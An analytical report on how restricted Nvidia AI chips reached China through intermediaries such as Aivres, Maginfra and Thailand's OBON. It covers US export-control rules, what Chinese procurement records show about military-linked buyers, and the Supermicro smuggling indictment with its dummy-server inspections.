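Indosat would not buy until it had a major customer for the computing, so Aivres found INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Its founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who also heads an AI institute at Fudan University. Fudan representatives joined the negotiations, according to the Journal's sources, though INF alone signed the contract with Indosat. By October 2025 the racks had arrived and technicians were setting them up. INF planned to train models for financial analysis and for scientific work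 such as drug discovery.

Summaries of the Journal's report disagree about where the racks ended up. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation* describes them as "delivered to Chinese shores". But ZeroHedge's *How China Grabbed Nvidia Racks Through Secret Jakarta Loophole* and Tom's Hardware both place them in Indonesia, and ZeroHedge quotes the Journal as putting the chips in a data centre "wedged between a private school and an upscale apartment complex". Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that INF never gets physical access to the chips, according to Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen*.

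PC Gamer's version also contradicts itself. The same article says lawyers found the arrangement compatible with US export rules, but shipping Blackwell chips to China without a licence would have clearly violated those rules. The racks almost certainly went to Jakarta and were still there when the Journal published its report in November 2025.

The argument that the deal was lawful has several steps:

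- Nvidia could sell to Aivres because Aivres is an American company that BIS had not listed.
- Aivres could ship to Jakarta because, with the AI Diffusion Rule abandoned, no general licence requirement covered Indonesia.
- Indosat, INF and Fudan were all absent from the Entity List.
- INF was renting computing, and the rules mainly governed where the hardware went.

The lawyers attached one condition. INF must not use the chips to help China with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

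It is unclear who would notice if INF broke that condition. INF told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Sinha said that all of Indosat's foreign customers, American or Chinese, go through the same regulation. Neither assurance includes an inspection of what INF runs on the machines. Critics say Beijing could compel INF to help the state even if its work is civilian today. If the AI Diffusion Rule had been in force, US officials could have examined the customer's intentions before the racks shipped. Without the rule, "the government is pushing it on the companies to do their own due diligence," said Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden.

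Aivres was the company best placed to do that diligence, because it had introduced the end user to the buyer and knew INF's name before the sale went through. But there was no licence application in which Aivres had to name INF. Aivres also had little commercial reason to be selective, since finding a Chinese customer had made the sale possible.

### Maginfra, down the street from Inspur

The New York Times also found that an electronics manufacturer in Malaysia has been shipping servers to Maginfra in China. The same manufacturer has dealings with Inspur's American and Singaporean affiliates, as well as with others in Hong Kong and on the Chinese mainland. According to ImportGenius data, Maginfra's server imports from Malaysia came to over $700 million in one six-month period.

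Maginfra is a strange company to spend that much. It dates from 2025, belongs to the Chinese government and has almost no public profile. A reporter who went to its listed address found a small locked room with a few chairs and empty desks. People working on the same floor had never seen anyone use it, and the building's receptionists had not heard of Maginfra.

Maginfra has no direct link to Inspur on paper, but it has many indirect ones. It is down the street from Inspur's headquarters, and the two companies' websites are very similar. The legal representative of Maginfra's parent has held positions at companies affiliated with Inspur's subsidiaries or investment partners. According to the data platform WireScreen, many of Maginfra's registered patents came from inventors who had worked for Inspur.

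Some of these links have an innocent explanation, since a new server company in Jinan would naturally hire engineers from the largest one in town, and state-owned firms in one province may well share managers. The hiring does not explain why the websites look alike, or why a firm with an empty office was getting so much equipment from a manufacturer that also deals with Inspur. William George, ImportGenius's director of research, concluded that the arrangement looked like a "state-sponsored Chinese network for bypassing export controls". That is his interpretation of the records, and the US government has not publicly accused Maginfra of anything like this. Neither Maginfra nor Inspur responded to the newspaper.

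Chinese contracts and procurement notices show Maginfra supplying high-performance computers to state-owned firms and universities, including some universities with ties to defence research. In November 2025 it agreed to sell $165 million of high-performance computing technology to a division of a state-owned bank, according to a filing on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange.

In 2026 the Trump administration granted a licence covering sales of Nvidia's H200 to Maginfra, according to documents that The New York Times saw. BIS relaxed its H200 policy that January, but if Maginfra is effectively part of Inspur's network, the licence is still hard to reconcile with the policy of denial that BIS applies to IEIT. BIS may not have known about Maginfra's connections to the network, most of which emerge only from comparing patents, personnel and trade data. It may also have known and judged them too weak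 to matter.

About ten Chinese companies had licences to buy Nvidia chips by May 2026, but in mid-July a US trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Beijing was the main obstacle because its planning agency had to approve each purchase. Larger deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent later that summer. RedState reports that in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China.

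### Working out a server's contents from its price

The case that Maginfra imported restricted chips depends largely on prices. The import entries don't describe the servers or their chips in detail, but they do indicate what each unit cost. The New York Times and ImportGenius compared those prices with those of ordinary servers and AI servers, and identified more than 1,500 servers with prices consistent with high-end AI machines.

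The reasoning is sensible because the chips make up most of the price of an AI server. According to an unrelated California smuggling indictment cited by CBS News, 100 servers with H100 chips were worth more than $22 million, or about $220,000 each. At that price, Maginfra's 1,500 servers would account for $330 million, nearly half of its imports in the period. Even if they accounted for the entire $700 million, they would average about $470,000 each. Most ordinary servers cost far less than either price.

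But a high price can have other explanations. A server with a lot of memory and storage can be very expensive without containing any AI chips, and a customs entry might count a whole rack as one unit. The declared value may also be wrong, because the companies reporting it have their own reasons to overstate or understate it. A company hiding AI servers could declare low values for them, in which case 1,500 would be too low a count.

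Even if the machines were AI servers, an investigator would need to know which chips they held, because weaker models may not need a licence. A licence could also have covered some of them, but the H200 licences can explain very little of the trade if it took place before the summer of 2026, because hardly any licensed chips had moved by then. The records connect Inspur's companies to the Malaysian manufacturer and the manufacturer to Maginfra, but a manufacturer buys from many suppliers, so a server that left for China may not contain anything that Inspur's network sent.

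The circumstances make it more likely that the servers contained restricted chips than the prices alone would. Maginfra sells high-performance computers, and some of its customers were looking for servers with advanced chips. One could reasonably think that at least some of the 1,500 servers probably contained restricted chips. Serial numbers or a physical inspection would show whether they did, and customs officers or Nvidia could check these much more easily than a newspaper could.

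### The 50 per cent rule

BIS had meanwhile tried to deal with unlisted subsidiaries in general. Its Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025 and usually called the 50 per cent rule, would automatically extend a listing to any foreign company of which listed parties own at least half. The rule would count indirect ownership and add together the stakes of different listed owners, so it would cover a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another, as The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains.

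A covered company would take on its listed owners' restrictions. If those restrictions differed, the strictest would apply, even if the owner subject to them held a smaller stake, according to Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026). The company would also inherit an owner's exposure to the foreign direct product rule, which matters for companies below IEIT in the ownership chain because IEIT is designated under that rule.

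The rule operated for only about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which Beijing suspended export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The two governments later extended the truce, and BIS extended the suspension to match, until 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the restrictions will then return unless BIS acts again, because the agency has neither withdrawn nor changed the rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises exporters that they still have a duty to look into a customer's listed owners during the suspension.

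Even if the rule were in force, it would not cover Aivres, because it exempts American companies no matter how large a share a listed party owns. Nvidia could keep selling to Aivres in California, and Aivres would remain responsible for its own exports.

The rule would probably not cover Maginfra either, for a different reason. It applies only to companies owned by a listed party, and there is no public evidence that Inspur Group or IEIT owns any of Maginfra. A shared owner does not count unless that owner is itself on a list. Shared managers, former employees and similar websites do not count either, because the rule covers ownership, not control without shares. An exporter who noticed such ties would have good reason to investigate further, but the ties would not trigger an automatic ban.

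The rule might not have closed the original gap in Inspur's listing. If Inspur Group held about a third of IEIT in 2023, as it did in 2025, then unless other listed parties held enough of the remaining shares, IEIT would have fallen below the threshold and BIS would still have had to name it separately. Now that IEIT itself is listed, the rule would cover foreign companies such as KAYTUS in Singapore if IEIT owned at least half of them, so BIS would not have to find and list each one.

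Aivres's trade with South-East Asia has run into a different restriction. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives data-centre operators in Malaysia 90 days to obtain a US licence, and they must show that they do not lease capacity to restricted Chinese entities, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). The rule also names Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a heightened risk of diversion. It applies to the data centre and its tenants, whatever the server maker's nationality. Nvidia responded by telling Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to suspend shipments to the four South-East Asian countries, the Financial Times reported. Bankers then stopped extending $500 million in credit for Aolani's ByteDance project, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, and ByteDance might reportedly be lost as a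 customer.

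## Chinese procurement records: tracing servers to military-linked buyers

Chinese universities, state companies and military units publish notices of many of their purchases. Reporters learned of Maginfra's sales to universities with defence ties partly from such notices. Outsiders can sometimes use them to identify who bought a restricted server in China when its maker does not know or says it does not know. The notices often also list the reseller and the price, but they rarely show how the chips got into the country, which export-control investigators most need to know.

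### What a notice contains

A buyer normally publishes a tender that describes what it wants and invites bids, and later an award notice with the winner and the price. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes one small award. The notice, posted on the government's procurement website on 17 June 2026, shows that Qiyuan Jiasu, a company in Tianjin, won a contract from the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan for 148,500 yuan, about $22,000. It lists an RTX 5090 and a DGX Spark, the names of an Nvidia graphics card and an Nvidia desktop AI computer. It gives the brand as Yixin, which belongs to Qiyuan Jiasu, and the quantity as "one batch".

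The notice doesn't show how many machines the centre bought or exactly which models they were. The standard RTX 5090 needs a licence for China, but Nvidia also makes the RTX 5090 D and D v2 for the Chinese market, and whoever typed the notice may have left off the suffix. The DGX Spark is on open sale in China, but the centre has been on the Entity List since 2021, so a supplier may still need a licence to sell one to the centre.

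An award also does not prove delivery, as The Wire China warns in its own study of these records. The supplier may never find the chips. A tender without an award is even weaker evidence, because it shows only what a buyer wanted. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that military buyers faced failed tenders and supplier shortages.

Buyers sometimes confirm publicly that they have the chips. A professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertises his laboratory's eight H200 chips, according to a Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, carried by NDTV. Several blacklisted institutions say on their websites that they use older Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Straits Times as *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*.

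### Working out which chip is inside

Many notices name the chip. When a notice names only a server, researchers look up what the manufacturer puts in that model. Some models take only one generation of Nvidia board, so the model number identifies the chip almost as well as its name would. Others accept several kinds of card, so researchers have to look for other clues, such as the number of cards or the memory on each.

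For a New York Times article in August 2024, C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for restricted chips and for servers that would contain them. It identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought such chips after the October 2022 controls.

Memory size can help identify the chip a buyer wants, but it often fits more than one. A card with 80 gigabytes could be an A100, an H100, or one of the A800 and H800 versions that Nvidia made for China. According to Live in the Future, a website summarising a Jamestown Foundation study, several Chinese universities asked in late 2025 for "domestic chips" with exactly 141 gigabytes, the amount in Nvidia's H200. The site says no Chinese chip then in production could match that, so the universities were probably seeking the H200, though the requests do not show that they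 got it.

A server's brand can also mislead researchers about the chips inside. WireScreen found that military units often wanted Nvidia chips in servers from Sugon or Inspur, which the PLA approves as domestic brands. Such a purchase looks domestic on paper, so a researcher who searched only for Supermicro or Dell would miss it. Neither company would have had any part in the sale.

### Who counts as military-linked

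A buyer is easiest to identify as military-linked when the procurement notice comes from a PLA unit. The Wire China also counted organisations on the Entity List, subsidiaries of sanctioned defence contractors, and purchasers whose names are concealed in the official data. The last category is the least certain, because a concealed name generally indicates a sensitive state body, which may not be military. By this definition, at least 23 Chinese companies in Nvidia's partner directory have won bids from military-linked buyers since 2022. The contracts averaged about 1.7 million yuan ($250,000), but the records do not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

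Universities are harder to classify. The best-known group with close ties to the defence industry is the "Seven Sons of National Defence". For other universities, researchers often turn to the China Defence Universities Tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. The tracker includes risk ratings, and ASPI says its profiles cover defence contracts, industry partnerships and military ties. PLA contract awards are another source, since they show whom the military pays. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined the 15 organisations that won the most AI-related military contracts in its data and found that 11 were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties.

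Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, one of the Seven Sons, works on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters report, found that the university bought two H200s in October 2026 for its management school. Its cybersecurity school, which has rented servers with the same chip, is a more obvious worry because, according to The Straits Times, it says it has a national defence innovation team and that many of its graduates go on to serve in military units. Which school has the chips matters little for licensing, because the whole university is listed, but it matters a good deal for any claim that the chips helped to build weapons, since some departments may do no military research.

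### Military orders before the chip controls

CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) covers a time when this trade was mostly legal. It examined 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips. The count covered GPUs, chips that customers can reprogramme after manufacture, and chips built for a single kind of task. Nearly all came from American designers, including Nvidia, Intel and Xilinx (now part of AMD). CSET found no public orders from these buyers for high-end AI chips by Chinese designers such as Huawei's HiSilicon, Sugon or Hygon.

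The military bought the chips through intermediaries. CSET identified seven, none of them on a US list of restricted end users, and concluded that probably none of the 97 chips had needed a licence from the United States or any other government. The study is therefore evidence of the PLA's demand for chips and of how it buys them, but not of smuggling.

CSET doubted that blacklisting buyers and suppliers would work, because a new intermediary could replace any that Washington listed, and because the PLA often bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies that had bought the chips for themselves. CSET recommended controls based on what a chip can do instead of who says they will use it. BIS imposed controls of that kind on China in October 2022. CSET had been more cautious about a general embargo on chips for China, which it thought would alienate allies and endanger the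 American chip industry.

### Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte

In 2024 Reuters reviewed hundreds of tender documents and found that ten Chinese organisations, including universities and research institutes, had obtained advanced Nvidia chips in servers made by Supermicro, Dell and the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. Thubron writes in TechSpot's *Resellers are enabling China to access Nvidia AI chips* that small resellers supplied the servers. The resellers filled the tenders between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024, at prices from about $10,000 to $259,000.

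The United States had only just extended its controls to the A800, the H800 and one gaming card, so resellers could have had plenty of stock from before the restrictions. Nvidia said the products specified in the tenders were exported and available before the restrictions, and made up "a negligible fraction" of its worldwide sales. Reuters could not determine whether the resellers were selling old stock. Trading in the chips is legal in China.

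Selling old stock may still break US rules if the buyer is on the Entity List. The rules cover transfers to a listed organisation as well as exports, so a chip that entered China lawfully can need a licence before a reseller supplies it to a blacklisted university. Washington would find this very difficult to enforce against a small shop in Xi'an.

The three server makers said they complied with export restrictions. Supermicro added that the products were older models and that the suppliers were not known customers. Dell said it had found no evidence that it had shipped products configured with the restricted chips, and that it would keep investigating. Both statements could be true even if Reuters was right about every server. A reseller can buy a Supermicro machine from another reseller, or put restricted cards into a Dell server that left the factory without them, in which case Dell's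 records would show a lawful sale.

In March 2026 Eduardo Baptista of Reuters found that four Chinese universities had bought Supermicro servers with restricted chips over the previous year. Two of them, Beihang University in Beijing and Harbin Institute of Technology, have links to the PLA, belong to the Seven Sons and are on the Entity List. Beihang bought a workstation built on a Supermicro system with four A100s, and Harbin bought a Supermicro system with eight. Two more universities, one linked to the military, had sought similar machines, but it was unclear whether they got them.

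Nvidia's 2024 explanation fits these purchases less well, because by March 2026 the United States had restricted the A100 for more than three years. Someone may still have imported the chips legally in 2021 and sold them second-hand. Baptista could not establish where the servers came from. Supermicro declined to comment on the documents, and Nvidia said it worked closely with customers and the US government on compliance. A week earlier, US prosecutors had charged Supermicro's co-founder and two other people with helping to smuggle servers to China, but Baptista did not link the universities' servers to that alleged scheme.

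Reuters returned to the subject in November 2026 with 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. The Insider's *Китайские военные университеты закупают запрещенные американские ИИ-чипы Nvidia в обход санкций США*, a Russian summary, gives several purchases besides the one by Northwestern Polytechnical. Together with Baptista's two examples, they look like this:

| Buyer | Date | Chips | Price (yuan) | Price per chip (yuan) |
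|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbin Institute of Technology | July 2025 | 8 A100s, Supermicro system | Not reported | – |
| Beihang University | March 2026 | 4 A100s, Supermicro system | Not reported | – |
| Wuhan University of Technology | June 2026 | An H100 server and 4 A100s | Not reported | – |
| Shenzhen University | September 2026 | 3 H100s | 769,800 | 257,000 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | October 2026 | 2 H200s | 874,700 | 437,000 |
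| Beihang University | 2026 | 4 A800s | 489,000 | 122,000 |

The H200s are the hardest to explain as old stock, because Nvidia introduced that chip after the 2022 controls and could never sell it freely in China. The reseller, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, might have obtained two imported under one of the new licences, but those licences restrict resale and do not lift the ban on listed universities. Otherwise, the most likely source is smuggling. The record does not show which it was, and Financial Express' *China military-linked university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist* notes that the record does not establish that anyone violated US export controls.

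Northwestern Polytechnical also signed five contracts to rent computing from Chinese companies. In January 2026 its cybersecurity school agreed to rent two servers, each with eight H200s, for seven months at about 441,000 yuan per server. Eight H200s would cost 3.5 million yuan at the price the management school paid, about eight times as much as the rental. Reuters could not determine where the rented servers were. If they were in China, they had probably arrived illegally, because Reuters still knew of no confirmed licensed sales in late March. The chips would not have had to enter China if the servers were abroad. In either case, the university's name would not appear on the server maker's invoice.

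### C4ADS's 56 chips and 50 shipments

*Covert Compute* (C4ADS, September 2026) combined Chinese government records with trade and corporate data and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. An earlier C4ADS fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), puts the total at 11.9 million yuan, or about 213,000 yuan a chip. Buyers often included the chips in large orders with many other products, and regional resellers without Nvidia credentials often handled the sales.

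The fact sheet gives four examples, which vary a good deal in strength:

- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute under the industry ministry, awarded a contract for four A100s. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.
- Peking University's Health Science Centre awarded a contract for Nvidia networking equipment, Dell storage and a Huawei server, for a hospital's AI platform. The entry names no AI chip.
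- Minzu University awarded a contract for a facial-recognition server. C4ADS objects to it because of China's surveillance of ethnic minorities.
- Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to operate a container terminal remotely. It had not yet awarded the contract.

C4ADS says that most of the buyers have ties to "the Chinese government and China's defense industrial base". This combined category is broad, because all public universities in China have ties to the government. The evidence for defence ties in the four examples is modest. C4ADS relies on ASPI's tracker for Peking University's "indirect" ties to the defence industry. It uses corporate records to show that Shanghai Maritime University has supplied a ship-design institute that belongs to a state defence manufacturer. It documents the telecoms academy's link to a ministry, but doesn't document any defence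 link for Minzu University. None of the stated purposes is military, although a buyer could misstate its purpose. It would be wrong to describe the 56 chips as being for the PLA.

C4ADS used trade data, not procurement notices, to identify 50 exports of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the shipments included A100s and H100s, and that two Hong Kong companies dominated the imports. One of them traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025. If that trade is part of the $13.4 million, it makes up nearly two-thirds of the total, and the "consistent pattern" that C4ADS sees depends rather heavily on one importer.

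C4ADS calls these shipments diverted. Some of the paperwork looks odd, with missing weights and insurance costs and suspiciously round values. But Vietnam has chip-testing plants, so a company could have a legitimate reason to send chips there from Taiwan. C4ADS also treats the shipments and the university purchases as separate routes, so the shipments do not explain where the universities got their chips.

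### What a few dozen chips can show

Nvidia usually replies that the number of chips is tiny. A spokesperson told Bloomberg it would be "silly" to think the Chinese military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" when China has millions of its own chips. The 56 chips that C4ADS counted would fill only seven ordinary AI servers.

This reply works only if the records capture most of the trade, and they evidently do not. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, more than ten thousand times C4ADS's count. Unlike public bodies, private companies have no general duty to publish their purchases, and C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, over about six months. C4ADS itself says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

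Scaling the 56 up would be just as wrong, since nobody knows what share of purchases the notices represent. McFaul and Bresnick of CSET have analysed thousands of the PLA's AI procurement documents. They write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that these documents do not allow them to assess how widely the PLA uses American chips, and that many of them require domestic technology. Figures from different studies cannot sensibly be added together either, because some count chips while others count buyers or documents, and the same universities appear in several studies.

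WireScreen has the largest recent set, with more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 name a particular AI chip, and 177 name the A100. These totals cover years when the A100 was legal in China and include attempts that may have failed. John Costello, who wrote the study, said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military (Thubron, *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*). That is reasonable for the purchases WireScreen can document in detail, but not for every tender in the set.

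Some of the purchases in WireScreen's records are also much larger than a few dozen chips. The National University of Defense Technology, which has long been blacklisted, awarded a contract worth about $55 million for a cluster of 474 nodes, or individual computers. That is more than 30 times the value of the 56 chips C4ADS documented. The supplier was Digital China, a distributor listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange.

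Small purchases may still matter, depending on the work. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips, but adapting an existing one can take a single server, and Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school rented its H200s for that purpose. McFaul and Bresnick found that a PLA laboratory sought 16 H100s in May 2025 to support modelling of electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with Chinese language models. According to WireScreen, a military cyber unit wanted servers with A100-class chips to run Hashcat, a password-cracking program. Export controls that kept large clusters from the PLA might do very little to prevent either use.

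### Redacted and missing records

This research depends on what Chinese buyers choose to publish. Some already conceal their names, and WireScreen reports that buyers have responded to the controls by obscuring their procurement. Vague entries such as "one batch" or "domestic chips" can also obscure a purchase, whether or not the buyer intends it.

Buyers or websites can also take notices down. Radio Free Asia linked to an archived copy of the Jinan notice, so readers could still check it if the original disappeared. C4ADS keeps many of the documents it cites in its own collection and offers them on request, which preserves the evidence but makes it slower for others to check. Neither practice helps when nobody copied a notice before it was removed, or when a university stops announcing purchases after embarrassing press coverage.

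Missing records would also make trends hard to interpret. If the A100 disappeared from Chinese notices next year, the controls might have worked, or buyers might have switched to newer chips, rented computing, or stopped naming the chip. Supermicro, Dell and Nvidia would still have their sales and warranty records, which China does not control. But to use them, an investigator would need a particular machine's serial number, not just the model name in a tender.

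## Supermicro and OBON: alleged diversion and Thailand's national AI programme

US prosecutors allege that smugglers put serial-number stickers on dummy Supermicro servers in South-East Asia to convince inspectors that the real ones had not gone to China. A serial number can link a server in China to its maker's records only if it is on the right machine. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men with conspiracy: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw denies the charges, and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, and no trial has yet tested their account.

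### The alleged route to China

Liaw and Chang worked with brokers whose customers were in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which summarises the indictment. The two men allegedly directed executives at a South-East Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers from Supermicro as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China.

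The defendants, the brokers and Company-1's executives allegedly used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide the scheme from Supermicro's compliance team. The chips involved were Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the court papers. Exporting any of them to China required a licence, and prosecutors say that neither the defendants nor Supermicro ever had one.

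The early legs of this route would have looked ordinary, because Supermicro manufactures in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands and has good reasons to move machines between them. Bloomberg has identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company. If that is right, Supermicro would not normally have needed a licence to sell to OBON unless Supermicro knew the servers would go on to China.

BIS would then have had no application to review before the servers left. The main check at that stage was inside Supermicro, whose staff had to approve each allocation of scarce machines. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user to get that approval.

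Prosecutors allege that two people at Supermicro knew a great deal about the real buyers, including the Chinese delivery locations, and used their positions to hide it from the colleagues responsible for stopping such sales. Sales staff at a server maker can evidently know things about an order that compliance staff do not.

### Purchases and proven diversion

The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, and that at least $510 million of servers went to China in breach of US law between late April and mid-May 2025. Almost every account of the case cites both sums, but the $510 million is the only amount that prosecutors specifically say in the statement went to China.

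News reports often merge the two. Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, wrote that the authorities had charged the men with smuggling roughly $2.5 billion of servers. That may be close to the truth, since prosecutors describe "massive quantities" going to China and a conspiracy to divert billions of dollars' worth. But in their statement they give no total for the servers that arrived there, and do not say whether Company-1 kept or resold any of the rest.

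Even the smaller sum, $510 million, is about 300 times the value of the 56 chips that C4ADS found in Chinese procurement notices. The unrelated Californian indictment implies a price of $220,000 for an eight-chip H100 server. At that price, $510 million would buy about 2,300 servers, with 18,500 chips in total. Servers with B200s cost more, so the real number was probably lower.

Prosecutors allege that about a fifth of two years' purchases went to China in roughly three weeks. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025, until the Trump administration dropped it that week. The deadline gave anyone moving chips through Thailand a reason to hurry, though the Justice Department does not give this explanation in its statement. Honest buyers in the region faced the same deadline, so a rush of orders that spring would not have looked especially suspicious to Supermicro.

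The scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Washington extended its controls to the A800 and H800 that month.

*Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) notes that some of the diverted servers might now qualify for a licence, because BIS has relaxed its policy on the H200, though not on the more powerful B200. The policy change doesn't make the earlier shipments lawful, but it may make it harder to persuade a jury that they were very dangerous.

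### The holds, the audits and the dummy servers

As Company-1's purchases grew, Supermicro's compliance team put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of helping Company-1's executives manage the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor, and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its servers.

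For an audit by Supermicro in August 2025, the defendants and their associates allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Prosecutors say they staged thousands of these replicas in all.

Some of the same replicas were in a Company-1 warehouse in December 2025, when the Commerce Department carried out an end-use check. Sun and another broker had allegedly unpacked them beforehand, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in Supermicro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded this. During the inspection, Sun made false statements to a Commerce Department officer, according to the indictment as reported by The Indian Express.

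The hair dryer is the best-known detail of the case, but press versions usually differ slightly from the Justice Department's account. Tom's Hardware reported that workers used it to move stickers from genuine servers to dummies. The Justice Department mentions only boxes and dummies, and by its account the genuine servers were no longer there. Someone might have removed the stickers before the servers left, or printed new ones. The men might also have been relabelling the August dummies to match a different list of serial numbers. Supermicro's records could probably help to establish how the dummies were labelled, because they should show which serial numbers it assigned to which orders.

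It is also unclear how well the dummies worked. The Justice Department describes the December display as "an attempt to pass" the inspection but does not say whether the officer believed it. The department does not give the result of the August audit either. Prosecutors had the surveillance footage when they brought charges three months later, but they have not said when they obtained it, so the inspectors may have been fooled or may already have been suspicious. The earlier holds more clearly failed, since Company-1 bought $2.5 billion of servers despite them.

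A check based on labels and photographs is weak against anyone who prepares for it. A matching serial number on a sticker doesn't prove that the original server is present, and a photograph of a full warehouse shows only the boxes, which in this case were apparently genuine. An inspector would learn much more by opening a few machines to confirm that the Nvidia boards were inside, switching them on, and comparing the serial numbers stored electronically in the hardware with the maker's records.

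This need not take long, because a small random sample can detect a large fraud. If a fraction *f* of the servers in a warehouse are dummies, an inspector who opens *n* of them at random has about a (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of finding only real ones. If half are dummies and the inspector opens ten, that chance is roughly one in a thousand. If only a tenth are dummies, the inspector would need to open about 44 to have a 99% chance of finding one. In the alleged scheme the real servers were gone, so opening almost any box would have revealed a dummy.

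The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses the sample. An auditor who is friendly to the customer, or whom the customer's staff lead to a particular pallet, could open a hundred boxes and learn nothing. The allegation about the auditor therefore seems to me at least as serious as the one about the hair dryer, since better equipment would not have helped if the people being audited had a say in who audited them.

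Fake servers are also easier to pass off in a warehouse, because nobody expects a boxed server to be running and its owner has an excuse for not switching it on. Software that reports a chip's location would have the same problem, since the chip has to be powered and connected. But a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI servers loses money every month they sit in boxes, because newer chips reduce what it can charge for the servers. Servers still in storage several months after delivery are therefore a reason to ask more questions, even if all the labels match.

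Nvidia says it gives no service or support to diverted systems, and argues that smuggled servers therefore tend not to last. This must inconvenience buyers in China, who have to find their own spare parts and technicians. But if anything close to $510 million of servers went there in three weeks, the buyers evidently considered them worth having without Nvidia's support.

### OBON, Siam AI and Alibaba

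The Justice Department did not name Company-1 in its statement. Bloomberg identified the company as OBON and reported, in The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*, that OBON had not responded to requests for comment. None of the three men charged in March worked for OBON, as far as the published descriptions show. Prosecutors accuse Company-1's executives of taking part in the scheme and mention two unnamed outside brokers, but the March indictment charged neither the executives nor the brokers.

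OBON helped create Siam AI, Thailand's national AI cloud company, so the case is awkward for Thailand's national AI programme as well as Supermicro. Siam AI has denied wrongdoing. OBON's role in creating the company does not show that Siam AI ordered or received any of the servers, or knew where they went. The Justice Department does not mention the Thai programme.

Alibaba was allegedly one of the final customers, but it denies receiving the banned hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* says further investigation "revealed" deliveries to Alibaba. That word is too strong for a press finding that the company disputes and no court has considered. The Justice Department refers only to customers in China. Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but prosecutors have not publicly said that any of these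 servers reached a military user.

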